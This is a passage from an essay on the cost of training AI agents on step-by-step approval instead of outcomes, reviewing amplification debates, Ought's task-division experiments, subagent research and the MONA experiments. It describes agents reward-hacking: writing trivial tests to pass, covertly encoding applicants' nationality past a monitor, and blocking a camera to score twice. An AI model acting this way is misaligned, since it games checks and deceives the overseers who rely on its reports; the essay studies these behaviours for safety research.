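Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from particular optimization pressures. He hoped to start with weak agents free of these pressures, then combine them in ways that added capability but no new pressures. He wasn't relying on the idea that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked, but he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide thinking into parts,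 and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

Yudkowsky also described a difficulty for anyone who has to approve a part. A team that asks for a program to solve a Rubik's Cube can run it and see whether it works, but it is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. A careful team needs to test for both, while a careless one can train only on whether the program solves the cube. Yudkowsky thought the added difficulties of alignment, including this one, could plausibly add two years to development. Christiano hoped that an overseer more intelligent than the agent, with some insight into its reasoning, would notice the hidden purpose. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone convinced him that such oversight was impossible.

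### The evidence from companies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that ordinary companies had already provided the evidence. He wrote that most people in large organizations are honestly trying to help but still coordinate badly. He gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows the law. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. He had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers. People have had strong financial reasons for centuries to solve this problem, but he thought they still had no good general solution.

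Wentworth called his argument an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. He also accepted that some problems divide well, as production lines show. But a developer who depends on dividing the work needs almost every hard problem to divide, because one part that can't be divided can ruin the whole result.

One reader had similar experiences designing hardware. On a team of ten, people had to keep explaining things to each other until their understanding of the project largely overlapped. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm, which a laser specialist working alone would have missed. The reader thought the project would collapse if a hundred people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth as much time on it.

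AI systems might divide work better than companies do. Wei Dai pointed out that economists mostly attribute inefficiency in firms to people's conflicting interests, which copies of one model might not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Rohin Shah argued that developers could put more effort into working out much better ways of cooperating, since they would have to teach these to only one model instead of to every employee. Wentworth accepted this point but thought somebody should test it on people first.

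Another participant proposed a self-described "crackpot" model, based mostly on programming projects, in which a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A team of 100 would finish a job ten times as fast as one person but use ten times as much labour, and a team of 10,000 would use a hundred times as much. A company in a hurry might accept the extra labour, but Christiano wanted the overhead to shrink as a share of the total as systems grow, and in this model it would keep rising.

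### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organization that studied how to divide thinking into small pieces, ran the kind of experiment Christiano had wanted. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a game from late 2018 in which programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles. Each worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the puzzle. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one. In total, 103 programmers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

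This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because 48 hours comes to only 72 minutes per puzzle, about as long as one person might have needed. Many chains ended before they had a fair chance. The longest chain is better evidence, since its 41 players spent almost seven hours on one puzzle without solving it. They probably failed because of an error in a single line of code. Finding it required understanding the whole program, and nobody managed that in ten minutes.

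One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the entire turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Another participant told Wentworth that when a group did succeed, it was usually because one person had ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

The length of the turns matters a great deal here. If each turn lasts T minutes and a player needs r minutes to catch up, the group uses

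T / (T − r)

times as much labour as it would if nobody had to catch up. When catching up takes eight minutes, ten-minute turns multiply the labour by five, and thirty-minute turns by only about 1.4. With eight-minute turns, the group never makes any progress. The same difficulty can therefore be a modest cost or an absolute limit, depending on the size of the pieces. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that a puzzle that might take one person five hours would take more than fifty times as long in ten-minute turns. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about turns of thirty minutes.

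Goldhaber and Evans cautioned that they hadn't carefully compared the relay with solo work, and that players might improve with practice. Short turns would also handicap a language model less than a person, because it can read ten pages in seconds. But the model would still have to understand a program well enough to find someone else's mistake.

Ought (2018) also tried dividing questions into a tree, as amplification does. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mainly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that would take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write. It concluded that dividing the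 work was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and was confident that the group could learn to answer these questions reliably with more practice and time.

### Approving one step without seeing the rest

Those experiments tested only how well people could divide work. Ought (2020) came closer to testing whether people could approve the parts separately. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that might undermine it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

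The experiment covered 49 claims, averaging about four steps each. When the judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. When they judged the steps, the system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and another reasonable rule lowered accuracy to 59%. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

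For a system built from approved steps, the 14 true claims that failed are as worrying as the false one that passed. A sound step passed about 81% of the time, so if steps passed or failed independently, a sound argument with ten steps would pass only 13% of the time. An overseer could send a rejected step back for improvement. This would help if the step were badly written, but it would help less if no short piece of evidence could show it was right. Ought examined twelve true claims that failed under one rule, and for half of them the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to make a convincing short argument.

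A false claim could also look true when the evidence against it was scattered. One expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from remarks throughout the review but not from any short quotation. In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the same rule, the judges didn't notice that an important part of the claim had no support. The second expert couldn't point this out, because they could add only quotations.

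The van report would have both kinds of step. An overseer can check a price against the manufacturer's price list without knowing anything else about the project. But the reasons to doubt a forecast of demand might be small hints in a dozen documents, and an overseer who saw only the forecast and its two best sources would probably approve it. Giving the overseer all the documents would fix this, but the overseer would then have to read more for every step.

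### A division always exists

There is now a mathematical answer to part of Yudkowsky's challenge. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, studied a language model that can pause its work and call a fresh copy of itself to solve a smaller problem. The copy returns only its answer, without its reasoning, and can call further copies in the same way. The local space is the length of the longest text that any one copy has to keep in view. For a problem of length n, Yang and colleagues proved that a model with local space proportional to S(n) can solve anything an ordinary computer program could solve in up to

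exp(O(S(n)))

steps, as long as S(n) is at least n. The O means that the proof ignores constant factors. A model that reasons in one continuous text would need exponentially more space to solve all the same problems, because it has to fit every step into that text.

One version of the proof starts with a program running on a simple computer that stores symbols on a long tape. A call can determine which symbol is at a certain position after a certain step by making further calls about the step before. Each call needs only the original problem and a few numbers that identify the step and position. Thirty binary digits are enough to number a billion steps.

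The proof shows that a division into small calls exists, but it doesn't limit the number of calls. Suppose each question about one step requires three answers about the step before. Tracing the program back through 20 steps would then take 5.2 billion calls to answer only 441 distinct questions. Saving the answers would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic model in the proof doesn't save them. The chain of calls waiting on one another can also grow exponentially with the local space, so the answer could take a very long time.

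The proof also assumes that a program for solving the problem already exists. Nobody has a program for deciding whether there is room for another van maker, and the theorem wouldn't help a model invent one. Even with a program, each call would resemble the work of the clerks Yudkowsky described. An overseer could confirm that each symbol followed correctly from the previous ones and still have no idea what the program was doing. The theorem shows that small pieces can add up to something very powerful, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could understand the pieces they were approving.

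The extra power also requires many levels of calls. With a fixed number of levels, the model can in principle do no more than a single agent that regularly summarizes its notes and deletes the originals. A coordinator with one layer of subagents therefore gains no theoretical power, though it may still work faster or make fewer mistakes.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained three copies of the same tiny model to determine who would win from positions in 4×4 Go. An exact solver supplied records of the search needed for each position, and each copy learned from them in a different format. The recursive model reproduced the full search for 91.8% of new positions, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote everything in one text. When the searches were longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5% and 1.0%.

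The experiment also produced some evidence that splitting reasoning into separate pieces makes it more reliable. The model that wrote everything in one text named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but did so with a valid search only 81.6% of the time. The recursive model named the right winner 99.2% of the time and had a valid search 96.9% of the time. But the solver had decided how to divide each search, so the models only had to learn to follow the division.

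### Finding the places to cut

For most practical work, no solver will divide the task, so an agent has to decide where to split it as it goes. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to identify good places to split. It builds a dependency graph of a finished task, in which each step is a point and an arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if removing the earlier step from the agent's record would make the later action significantly worse. An arrow is a bridge edge if removing it would split the graph into two unconnected pieces. Two agents could work on the pieces on either side of a bridge edge and pass a single result between them.

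In the van report, an agent might take thirty steps to find out what one manufacturer charges. If the rest of the report uses only the final price, the arrow that carries the price is a bridge edge. But if later steps also depend on a discount the agent found and on its reasons for ignoring an old price list, several arrows connect the two parts and none is a bridge edge. A subagent that returned only the price would then leave out information the later steps need.

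Cutting a task at a bridge edge reduces rereading. An agent that works alone rereads its whole record at every step, so a task with 300 steps of equal length requires 44,850 readings of earlier steps. If a bridge edge divides the task in half, each half requires 11,175. The agent doing the second half also rereads the first half's result at each of its 150 steps, which brings the total to 22,500, about half as many. Ten parts of 30 steps, joined by nine bridge edges, would require 4,620 readings, about a tenth of the original number.

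Yuan and colleagues proved that cutting at a bridge edge never increases this cost. Their proof assumes that the agent knows the whole course of the task in advance and cuts it correctly. It also does not account for the possibility that a single agent could read less by summarizing its record.

An overseer should benefit in the same way. If the van report had ten parts joined by bridge edges, then before each approval the overseer would need to read only the current part and the result passed into it. That comes to about 2.5 million tokens, compared with 22.6 million for rereading the whole record, and the overseer wouldn't have to rely on a summary.

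Yuan and colleagues then compared a single agent with three existing methods of organizing a team and with their own method, SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge. The teams had at most four agents and one layer of subagents. The table gives the scores, out of 100, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Test | One agent | Three generic team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
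| NL2Repo Bench (writing a complete software project) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The generic teams did worse than one agent on both programming tests. On Terminal Bench, they also read 22% to 49% more tokens for each task they solved. Yuan and colleagues found from the agents' records that programming tasks had fewer bridge edges than research or everyday tasks.

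On AgentIF-OneDay, the best generic team beat the single agent by 12 points and read about 23% more tokens. SAIGE did even better and read slightly fewer tokens than the single agent. On research reports, the test most like the van example, SAIGE gained almost four points and again read slightly fewer tokens. But it wrote nearly three times as many tokens as the single agent, and companies usually charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The results with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were similar, except that SAIGE scored slightly below the single agent on NL2Repo Bench.

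With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising the limit from four agents to six lowered SAIGE's score on AgentIF-OneDay from 71.8 to 64.0 and nearly doubled how much the agents read. The tasks had an average of only 2.82 bridge edges, enough for about four parts, so the extra agents probably had no separate part to work on. Keeping the limit at four agents but allowing three layers of subagents lowered the score to 63.2, even though in theory only deep recursion lets a model solve problems that a single agent with good notes can't.

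Splitting a task in the wrong place seemed to do more damage than missing a chance to split it, since a subagent could be left waiting for information that never arrived. A system built from approved steps can't always avoid this by leaving the task whole, because its overseer needs pieces small enough to judge. None of the teams in this experiment had an overseer approving each step, and neither model had learned from approval alone. The results therefore show how dividing the work raises or lowers cost, excluding the cost of approval.

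### When one part cheats

So far, the parts have only made mistakes, but a part could also cheat, for instance by inventing a price instead of looking one up. If the other agents saw the overseer accept the invented price, they might start doing the same.

Cheating that spread like this would greatly increase how much checking an approved system needs. Suppose 2% of the van report's three hundred steps were dishonest and the overseer caught 95% of them. About one dishonest step would then get through in every three reports. If copying raised the dishonest share to 40%, about six would get through in every report. To restore the original rate of one in three reports, the overseer would have to catch 99.75% of dishonest steps, or a second overseer with the same success rate and independent errors would also have to check every step. The system would also have to redo more than a third of the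 work.

Wentworth warned that bad answers could spread through a large tree of calls even if every part meant well. One call might return a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing, the next call passes it up, and so does the one after that. Persuasive messages travel furthest whether or not they are true, and a bigger tree produces more of them.

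Strictly dividing the work should give some protection against agents copying each other's cheating, because each call receives only its own material. But agents working on a task with few bridge edges have to share much more of what they do, so cheating could spread most easily on the tasks that are hardest to divide.

### Which tasks carry the larger tax

The tax should be small when the parts of a task are mostly independent and an overseer can judge each part from a small amount of material, as when looking up the prices of twenty vans. Splitting such work can even save money, as it did in some tests of Recursive Language Models, and the savings could help pay for the checks.

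Systems built from approved steps should be at a much larger disadvantage on tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another. On Terminal Bench, dividing the work in a generic way lowered scores by five to nine points, and that doesn't include the cost of an overseer. SAIGE avoided most of that loss, but partly by leaving work undivided when it found no good place to split it. An overseer of undivided work has to read much more to judge any one step. For some problems, more reading wouldn't be enough, because the right step depends on an idea that can't be developed within a short call, so spending more on oversight wouldn't close the gap.

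A large job usually contains both kinds of work, and a few difficult steps can account for most of the cost that approval adds. Suppose approval makes 250 steps of the van report cost 1.2 times as much and the other 50, which depend on one another, cost five times as much. The report would cost about 1.8 times as much, and those 50 steps would account for four-fifths of the increase. The company could avoid most of the increase by giving all 50 steps to one long call and approving only the result. But those steps might include the decision about whether the market has room for a newcomer, and nobody would have checked how the model reached it.

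## Whether training on approval reaches what training on outcomes finds

An overseer who can judge every step of a task might still train a worse agent than a grader who scores only the result. The most direct evidence comes from experiments with MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method that Farquhar and his colleagues at Google DeepMind published in January 2025. A single agent does the whole task in these experiments, so they test training on approval but not dividing the work.

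### From the ordinary objective to MONA

Farquhar and colleagues start from the myopic objective, which keeps only the immediate reward from the sum that an ordinary agent learns to maximize. They then put foresight back through the overseer, so that at step i the agent learns to maximize

instantaneous rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ.

The first term is for what the step achieves immediately, and the second is for how much the overseer expects it to help with the rest of the task.

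Suppose the van agent can search either the trade press or job advertisements at step 12, and neither search brings an immediate reward. The overseer rates the trade press at 0.6 and the job advertisements at 0.2, but reports that use the advertisements usually get higher final scores. Ordinary training on the final score would teach the agent to search the advertisements. Purely myopic training would not teach it to choose one over the other. MONA would teach it to search the trade press, whether the higher scores came from better forecasts or from a flaw in the grader.

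The change to the training program is small. The agent runs the task to the end as usual. The program then splits the record of the run into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains on the steps with a standard algorithm. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from the approval.

Developers can also choose a longer optimization horizon. In the version with M-step myopia, training counts the instantaneous rewards for the current step and the next M steps, then adds the overseer's approval of the step after those. With M = 3, an action at step 12 is worth

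r₁₂ + γr₁₃ + γ²r₁₄ + γ³r₁₅ + approval₁₆.

Later rewards can still matter indirectly. Training at step 15 responds to rewards at steps 16 to 18, which changes what the agent does at step 15 and therefore what an action at step 12 leads to. A longer horizon usually produces a more capable agent with more opportunities to cheat, but not always. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and one that looks two steps ahead scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly.

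In theory, MONA doesn't have to lose any performance. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval of each step equals the future reward that an optimal agent would expect after it, MONA finds an optimal way to act. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would expect, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can also surpass the expert, which imitation can't, by finding a better action at each step. But the first result assumes an overseer who knows what an optimal agent could achieve from every position, and such an overseer would have little left to learn from outcomes.

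### Ten easy tests

In the main experiments, the ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same feedback. They differed only in whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten test cases and then wrote a program to pass them. A frozen copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, with a small deduction for length. Each problem also had ten to twenty hidden tests, which were not used in training.

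After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. In one problem, it had to write a program to sort a list of numbers. It wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Averaged over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less training reward but did better on the hidden tests.

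MONA removed the cheating because easy tests earned the agent nothing extra at the step where it wrote them. The agent could still cheat within a single step, and in some cases it wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. In the final version of the experiment, the deduction for length removed the benefit of doing this.

The agent also learned partly from outcomes, because the reward for the program depended on whether it passed the tests. Only the test-writing step relied on someone's advance judgement of its usefulness. Farquhar and colleagues also had to tell the model to act as a "bad programmer", because its earlier training had left it little room to improve on such problems.

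### A rule that costs reward

In the second experiment, the same model summarized invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based on its summary alone. It was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor deducted points if the summary referred to it.

Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. A rewarded decision earned 1 point and any other lost 1. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

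0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4,

while one that used it could average 1.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, yet the monitor found almost nothing wrong. The agent had learned to convey nationality indirectly. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

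The MONA agent's success here differs from its success on the coding task, where it did better work than the ordinary agent and only looked worse. Here, its advantage was that it followed the rule. It did make fewer rewarded decisions, so a lender who cared only about the reward would have preferred the ordinary agent.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about monitoring than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned points for referring to nationality. The ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so the penalty probably didn't cause the agent to hide it.

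After Farquhar and colleagues announced the method, a reader asked whether the overseer could do just as well by choosing the actions itself. A team member replied that true performance rose during training in both experiments. In the loan task, the agent and its overseer started as the same model, so the agent became better than the overseer was at the start. But the agent had also learned from the correct loan decisions, which the overseer didn't supply.

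### The blocked camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid. The agent earned a point for each of two boxes it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to score only once. But if the agent first blocked the camera with one box, it could then push both boxes into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from an ideal agent that pushed in only one box. They then added random errors to imitate a worse overseer, and varied the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that training took into account. With a horizon of one step, the trained agent did not learn to block the camera. Longer horizons made blocking more common.

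When the approval contained large errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because real rewards could then make up for those errors. Farquhar and colleagues could still find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating, but they could see every time it cheated by blocking the camera. A developer who couldn't detect the cheating would have trouble telling the right horizon from one that was too long.

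MONA also removed the habit from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. That figure comes from the best of three runs, but the others were similar. The result is encouraging for developers who switch to approval late, although a habit learned on a grid of sixteen squares may be much easier to remove than one learned by a large language model.

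A fourth experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no lasting cheating for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but went back to competing, just as they did under MONA.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the three successful experiments so that cheating would be rewarded and easy to see. They had tried more realistic tasks, but found it very hard at the time to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work on language models over many steps. Their results are good evidence that MONA can prevent a certain kind of cheating, but little evidence about how much MONA would reduce performance on everyday work with a reasonably accurate reward.

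### Six ways to approve a step

Farquhar and colleagues then tested what happens when approval depends on results. In a version of the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which decided on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. Training was still myopic, because the agent gained nothing from its own later decision, but the agent again learned to cheat by writing summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account.

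Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval in all, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer arrives at its approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the task itself, and whether the step would help | Rejects plans it couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rejects plans whose value it can't see |
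| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team | The predictor may expect a high score without revealing that it would come from cheating |
| Finishes the task itself, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning |

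The main coding and loan experiments used the second method. The version in which cheating returned resembles the fourth. Farquhar and colleagues ranked the rest by reasoning about the agent's incentives, and left others to measure how much performance each method gains and how much safety it loses.

In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' method, a member of the team suggested that people rating a long chain of reasoning might prefer several steps they could follow to one leap they couldn't, even if the leap was correct. The agent might then reach the same conclusion with more computation. But if nobody could break the leap into steps that people understood, the agent wouldn't learn to reach that conclusion.

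### When the overseer also has to learn

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a calculation that was perfect until the researchers added errors. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculation with two simple statistical models. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to cheating. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

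Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Google DeepMind had released, without fully repeating the training. The other row shows the best result with a learned overseer.

| Training | Runs with cheating | Runs with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

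The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is hard to interpret because the learned-overseer agent trained for only 1,536 steps, while the original runs took about a million. Most of Heath's results also come from a single run. More training might have produced a capable agent, or it might have brought the cheating back.

For the same reason, the 0% is weak evidence of safety. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The overseer also learned from examples that distinguished cheating from intended behaviour. A real overseer might not have such examples, because MONA is meant for situations in which nobody can reliably tell the two apart.

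### Marking steps in mathematics

Researchers have been comparing feedback on steps (process supervision) with feedback on answers for longer in mathematics. Process supervision isn't necessarily MONA, because training may still pass later rewards back to earlier steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level problems. One was trained to imitate people's worked solutions, and the other was trained to get the final answer right. They got almost the same share of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5% respectively. But when the final answer was right, the first model's reasoning contained a mistake 11.4% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the second. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" before correctly concluding that someone would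 use 12 face masks.

Another of their experiments came close to myopic training on approval. People marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a reward model (a model that scores another model's work) learned from these marks to judge whether the steps so far were correct. The student model then wrote 96 versions of each step, continuing each time from the one the reward model scored highest, and was trained to imitate the chosen steps. The method treated each step as a separate task, so earlier steps got no credit from later ones.

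The table compares this method with two that judged whole solutions. All three started from the model that had imitated people.

| What training selected for | Wrong answers, one attempt | Wrong answers, choosing from 96 attempts | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| High score from a reward model trained on final answers | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
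| High score for each step from a reward model trained on people's marks | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The step-by-step method did about as well as the others. It probably also generated a similar amount of text, since 96 versions of every step add up to about as much text as 96 complete solutions. This makes it one of the fairest early comparisons, but the problems took at most fifteen steps. The people marking the solutions could also see a correct one, and the reward model for steps started as a copy of the one trained on final answers.

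Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. The predictions of the reward model trained on final answers matched people's marks on the steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched the model's own training labels. Uesato and colleagues expected good results to be a weaker sign of good steps in other work, where an agent might raise its score by manipulating someone.

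Step-level feedback clearly outperformed feedback on final answers in an OpenAI experiment on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for individual steps, which would take about 6,700 hours at thirty seconds per label. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Step labels also gave better results in a smaller comparison where both kinds of reward model learned from the same solutions.

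Lightman and colleagues concluded that feedback on steps had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they tested only how well a reward model chooses between finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained on either kind of feedback, so it couldn't have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The people who labelled the steps also saw the correct final answers, which an overseer approving steps in advance often wouldn't have.

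### Step rewards that come from answers

Human labels are expensive, and much of the later work on step rewards does without them. *MM-PRM* (2025), a paper on visual mathematics problems, describes the usual alternative, in which a program takes a partial solution, has the model finish it many times and counts how often the answer is right. If eight out of ten attempts succeed, the latest step gets a score of 0.8.

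This score measures results, although it rates each step separately, as approval does. It is close to the method that brought cheating back in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude step rewards worked out backwards from outcomes. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) similarly distinguishes early step rewards, which came from human or AI feedback, from more recent ones, which estimate the chance of future success. If the more recent kind works, that shows the value of better credit assignment, but it is little evidence about whether an overseer could have picked out the same steps in advance.

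### Answers alone

The Chinese company DeepSeek went the other way and dropped step rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason from a reward for correct final answers and another for using the right format. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training gives each answer the weight

(its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

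If four of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 follow the required format, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training applies an answer's weight to every part of it, including any bad steps in a correct answer. On a competition mathematics exam, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded those steps specifically.

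DeepSeek had tried step rewards early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the decision from DeepSeek's report, the company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct. It also concluded that using a model to reward steps would inevitably lead to reward hacking. *VTool-R1* (2025) gives an example from models that use tools to examine images. The models stopped using tools when developers penalized incorrect use, and when successful use was rewarded, they made tool calls that met the criteria but didn't help with the reasoning.

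These are real difficulties for approval, but models that judge whole answers have a similar weakness. DeepSeek avoided those models too when training on reasoning. For general questions, where no program could check the answer, it used a model trained on preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

*SeekJudge* (2026) measured the problem in agents that operate computers. A learned judge decided whether each training attempt had succeeded, and a rule-based check then evaluated the same attempt. Over 75 training steps, the success rate reported by one judge rose 25.0 points more than the rate from the rule-based check. With SeekJudge as the judge, the difference was 4.2 points. A developer training an agent to write van reports would have no rule-based check and would see only the judge's success rate.

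DeepSeek's success is therefore strong evidence for outcome training when a program can reliably recognize a right answer, but much weaker evidence about work like the van report, where both designs have to rely on somebody's judgement.

### When tasks get longer

Rewarding only the final answer also becomes less efficient as tasks grow. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of completing each part of a task and earns a reward only if every part is right. About one attempt in 17 succeeds if the task has eight parts, and about one in 5,200 if it has 24. With 24 parts, almost every group of 16 attempts would contain no successes, so the agent would learn nothing from it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, gives this as the reason credit assignment has become the field's central technical problem.

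*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that in such tasks the training signal weakens exponentially relative to the noise as the number of parts grows. It then compares several kinds of reward on artificial mathematics problems, using each to train the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 400 million tokens.

| Reward | Solved, 8-step problems | Solved, 16-step problems | Solved, 24-step problems |
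|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| A judge's rating of whether each segment is logical | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Milestones from a known solution, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

This comparison has the most closely matched training budgets of the recent ones, and training on the judge's ratings did badly. On the shortest problems, the model learned about half as well from the ratings as from final answers, and it learned little from either on the longer ones. But the judge, a Gemini model, rated whether the reasoning was logically consistent, not whether it was useful, so a model could get high ratings for sound steps that didn't help solve the problem. The overseer in MONA is supposed to give such steps low ratings.

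On real competition problems, the two training signals gave much closer results. With a somewhat larger model and a separate training set, the version with step ratings solved 54.2% of one exam and 36.7% of another, while the version trained on final answers solved 56.0% and 35.4%.

The milestone method did far better on the longer artificial problems, which shows how much feedback along the way can help. But its judge compared the model's work with a complete correct solution. No such solution exists for a new report on the van market, so an overseer would have to recognize progress without one.

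Search agents show a similar pattern. *TRACE* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching through documents. With a reward only for the final answer, the model scored 30.0. Adding a reward for each turn raised the score to about 36. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026), removing the turn-by-turn rewards used to train a team of search agents lowered the team's score by about 4 points on questions that needed one piece of information and about 15 on questions that needed several.

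Neither result is evidence for training on approval, because both systems calculated their turn rewards from the correct answer. In *TRACE*, a turn got a higher reward if it made that answer more likely. In *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, it got a higher reward if it brought the team's answer closer to the correct one. *TRACE* also passed evidence from later turns back to the searches that had led to them, which myopic training doesn't allow. With that part switched off, the score was 30.0 again.

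Rewarding steps separately can also change what an agent learns to do. *ZeroVLN* (2026) trained a navigation agent and found that credit for each round could reinforce a decision that reached the goal even if the agent later failed the task. Credit for the whole journey instead favoured finishing the task by an efficient route.

Training on the whole task can instead make individual steps worse. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that during training on programming tasks with several turns, the reward for the whole task rose by 0.331 while the average reward for individual steps fell by 0.097. Perhaps the agent had learned to make rough early attempts that gave it useful information. It might also have become careless because it could fix its mistakes later. An overseer who relied on the step scores would have discouraged the useful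 attempts as well as the carelessness.

### A comparison that is still missing

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of approval-only training and outcome training on long agent tasks with the same total compute. Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same feedback, but their language-model tasks had only two steps. Uesato and colleagues came close to matching the sampling, but on short problems. Fu and colleagues matched the number of training tokens, but their judge didn't look ahead.

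A comparison at equal compute would have to include the compute the overseer uses. Suppose each design has three million model calls for training on van reports, and each report takes 300 steps of one call each. Ignoring the grader's compute, the outcome-trained agent could write 10,000 reports and learn from 10,000 scores. If rating a step also takes one call, the approval-trained agent could write only 5,000 reports, but it would learn from 1.5 million ratings.

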